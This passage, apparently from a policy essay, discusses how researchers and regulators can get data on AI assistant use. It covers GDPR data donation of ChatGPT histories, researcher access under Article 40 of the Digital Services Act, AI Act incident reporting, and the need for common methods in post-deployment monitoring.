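The donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues had a right under European data protection law to copies of their ChatGPT histories, so the researchers didn't need OpenAI to approve their questions. But the right belongs to the user, so researchers need a volunteer for every history.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving researchers a right to data. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. It applies to an assistant only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers must show that they need the data and can protect it.

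The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Incident reporting may work for a sudden failure, but a gradual loss of variety in people's writing has no single incident to report.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments need information about how people use AI after its release, partly to notice when a region or industry relies on it too much. A law requiring developers to report this information would have to specify the questions, the sampling method and a common test for the classifiers. If each developer chose its own, a regulator would have trouble comparing their figures, just as it is hard to compare Google's with Stanford's.
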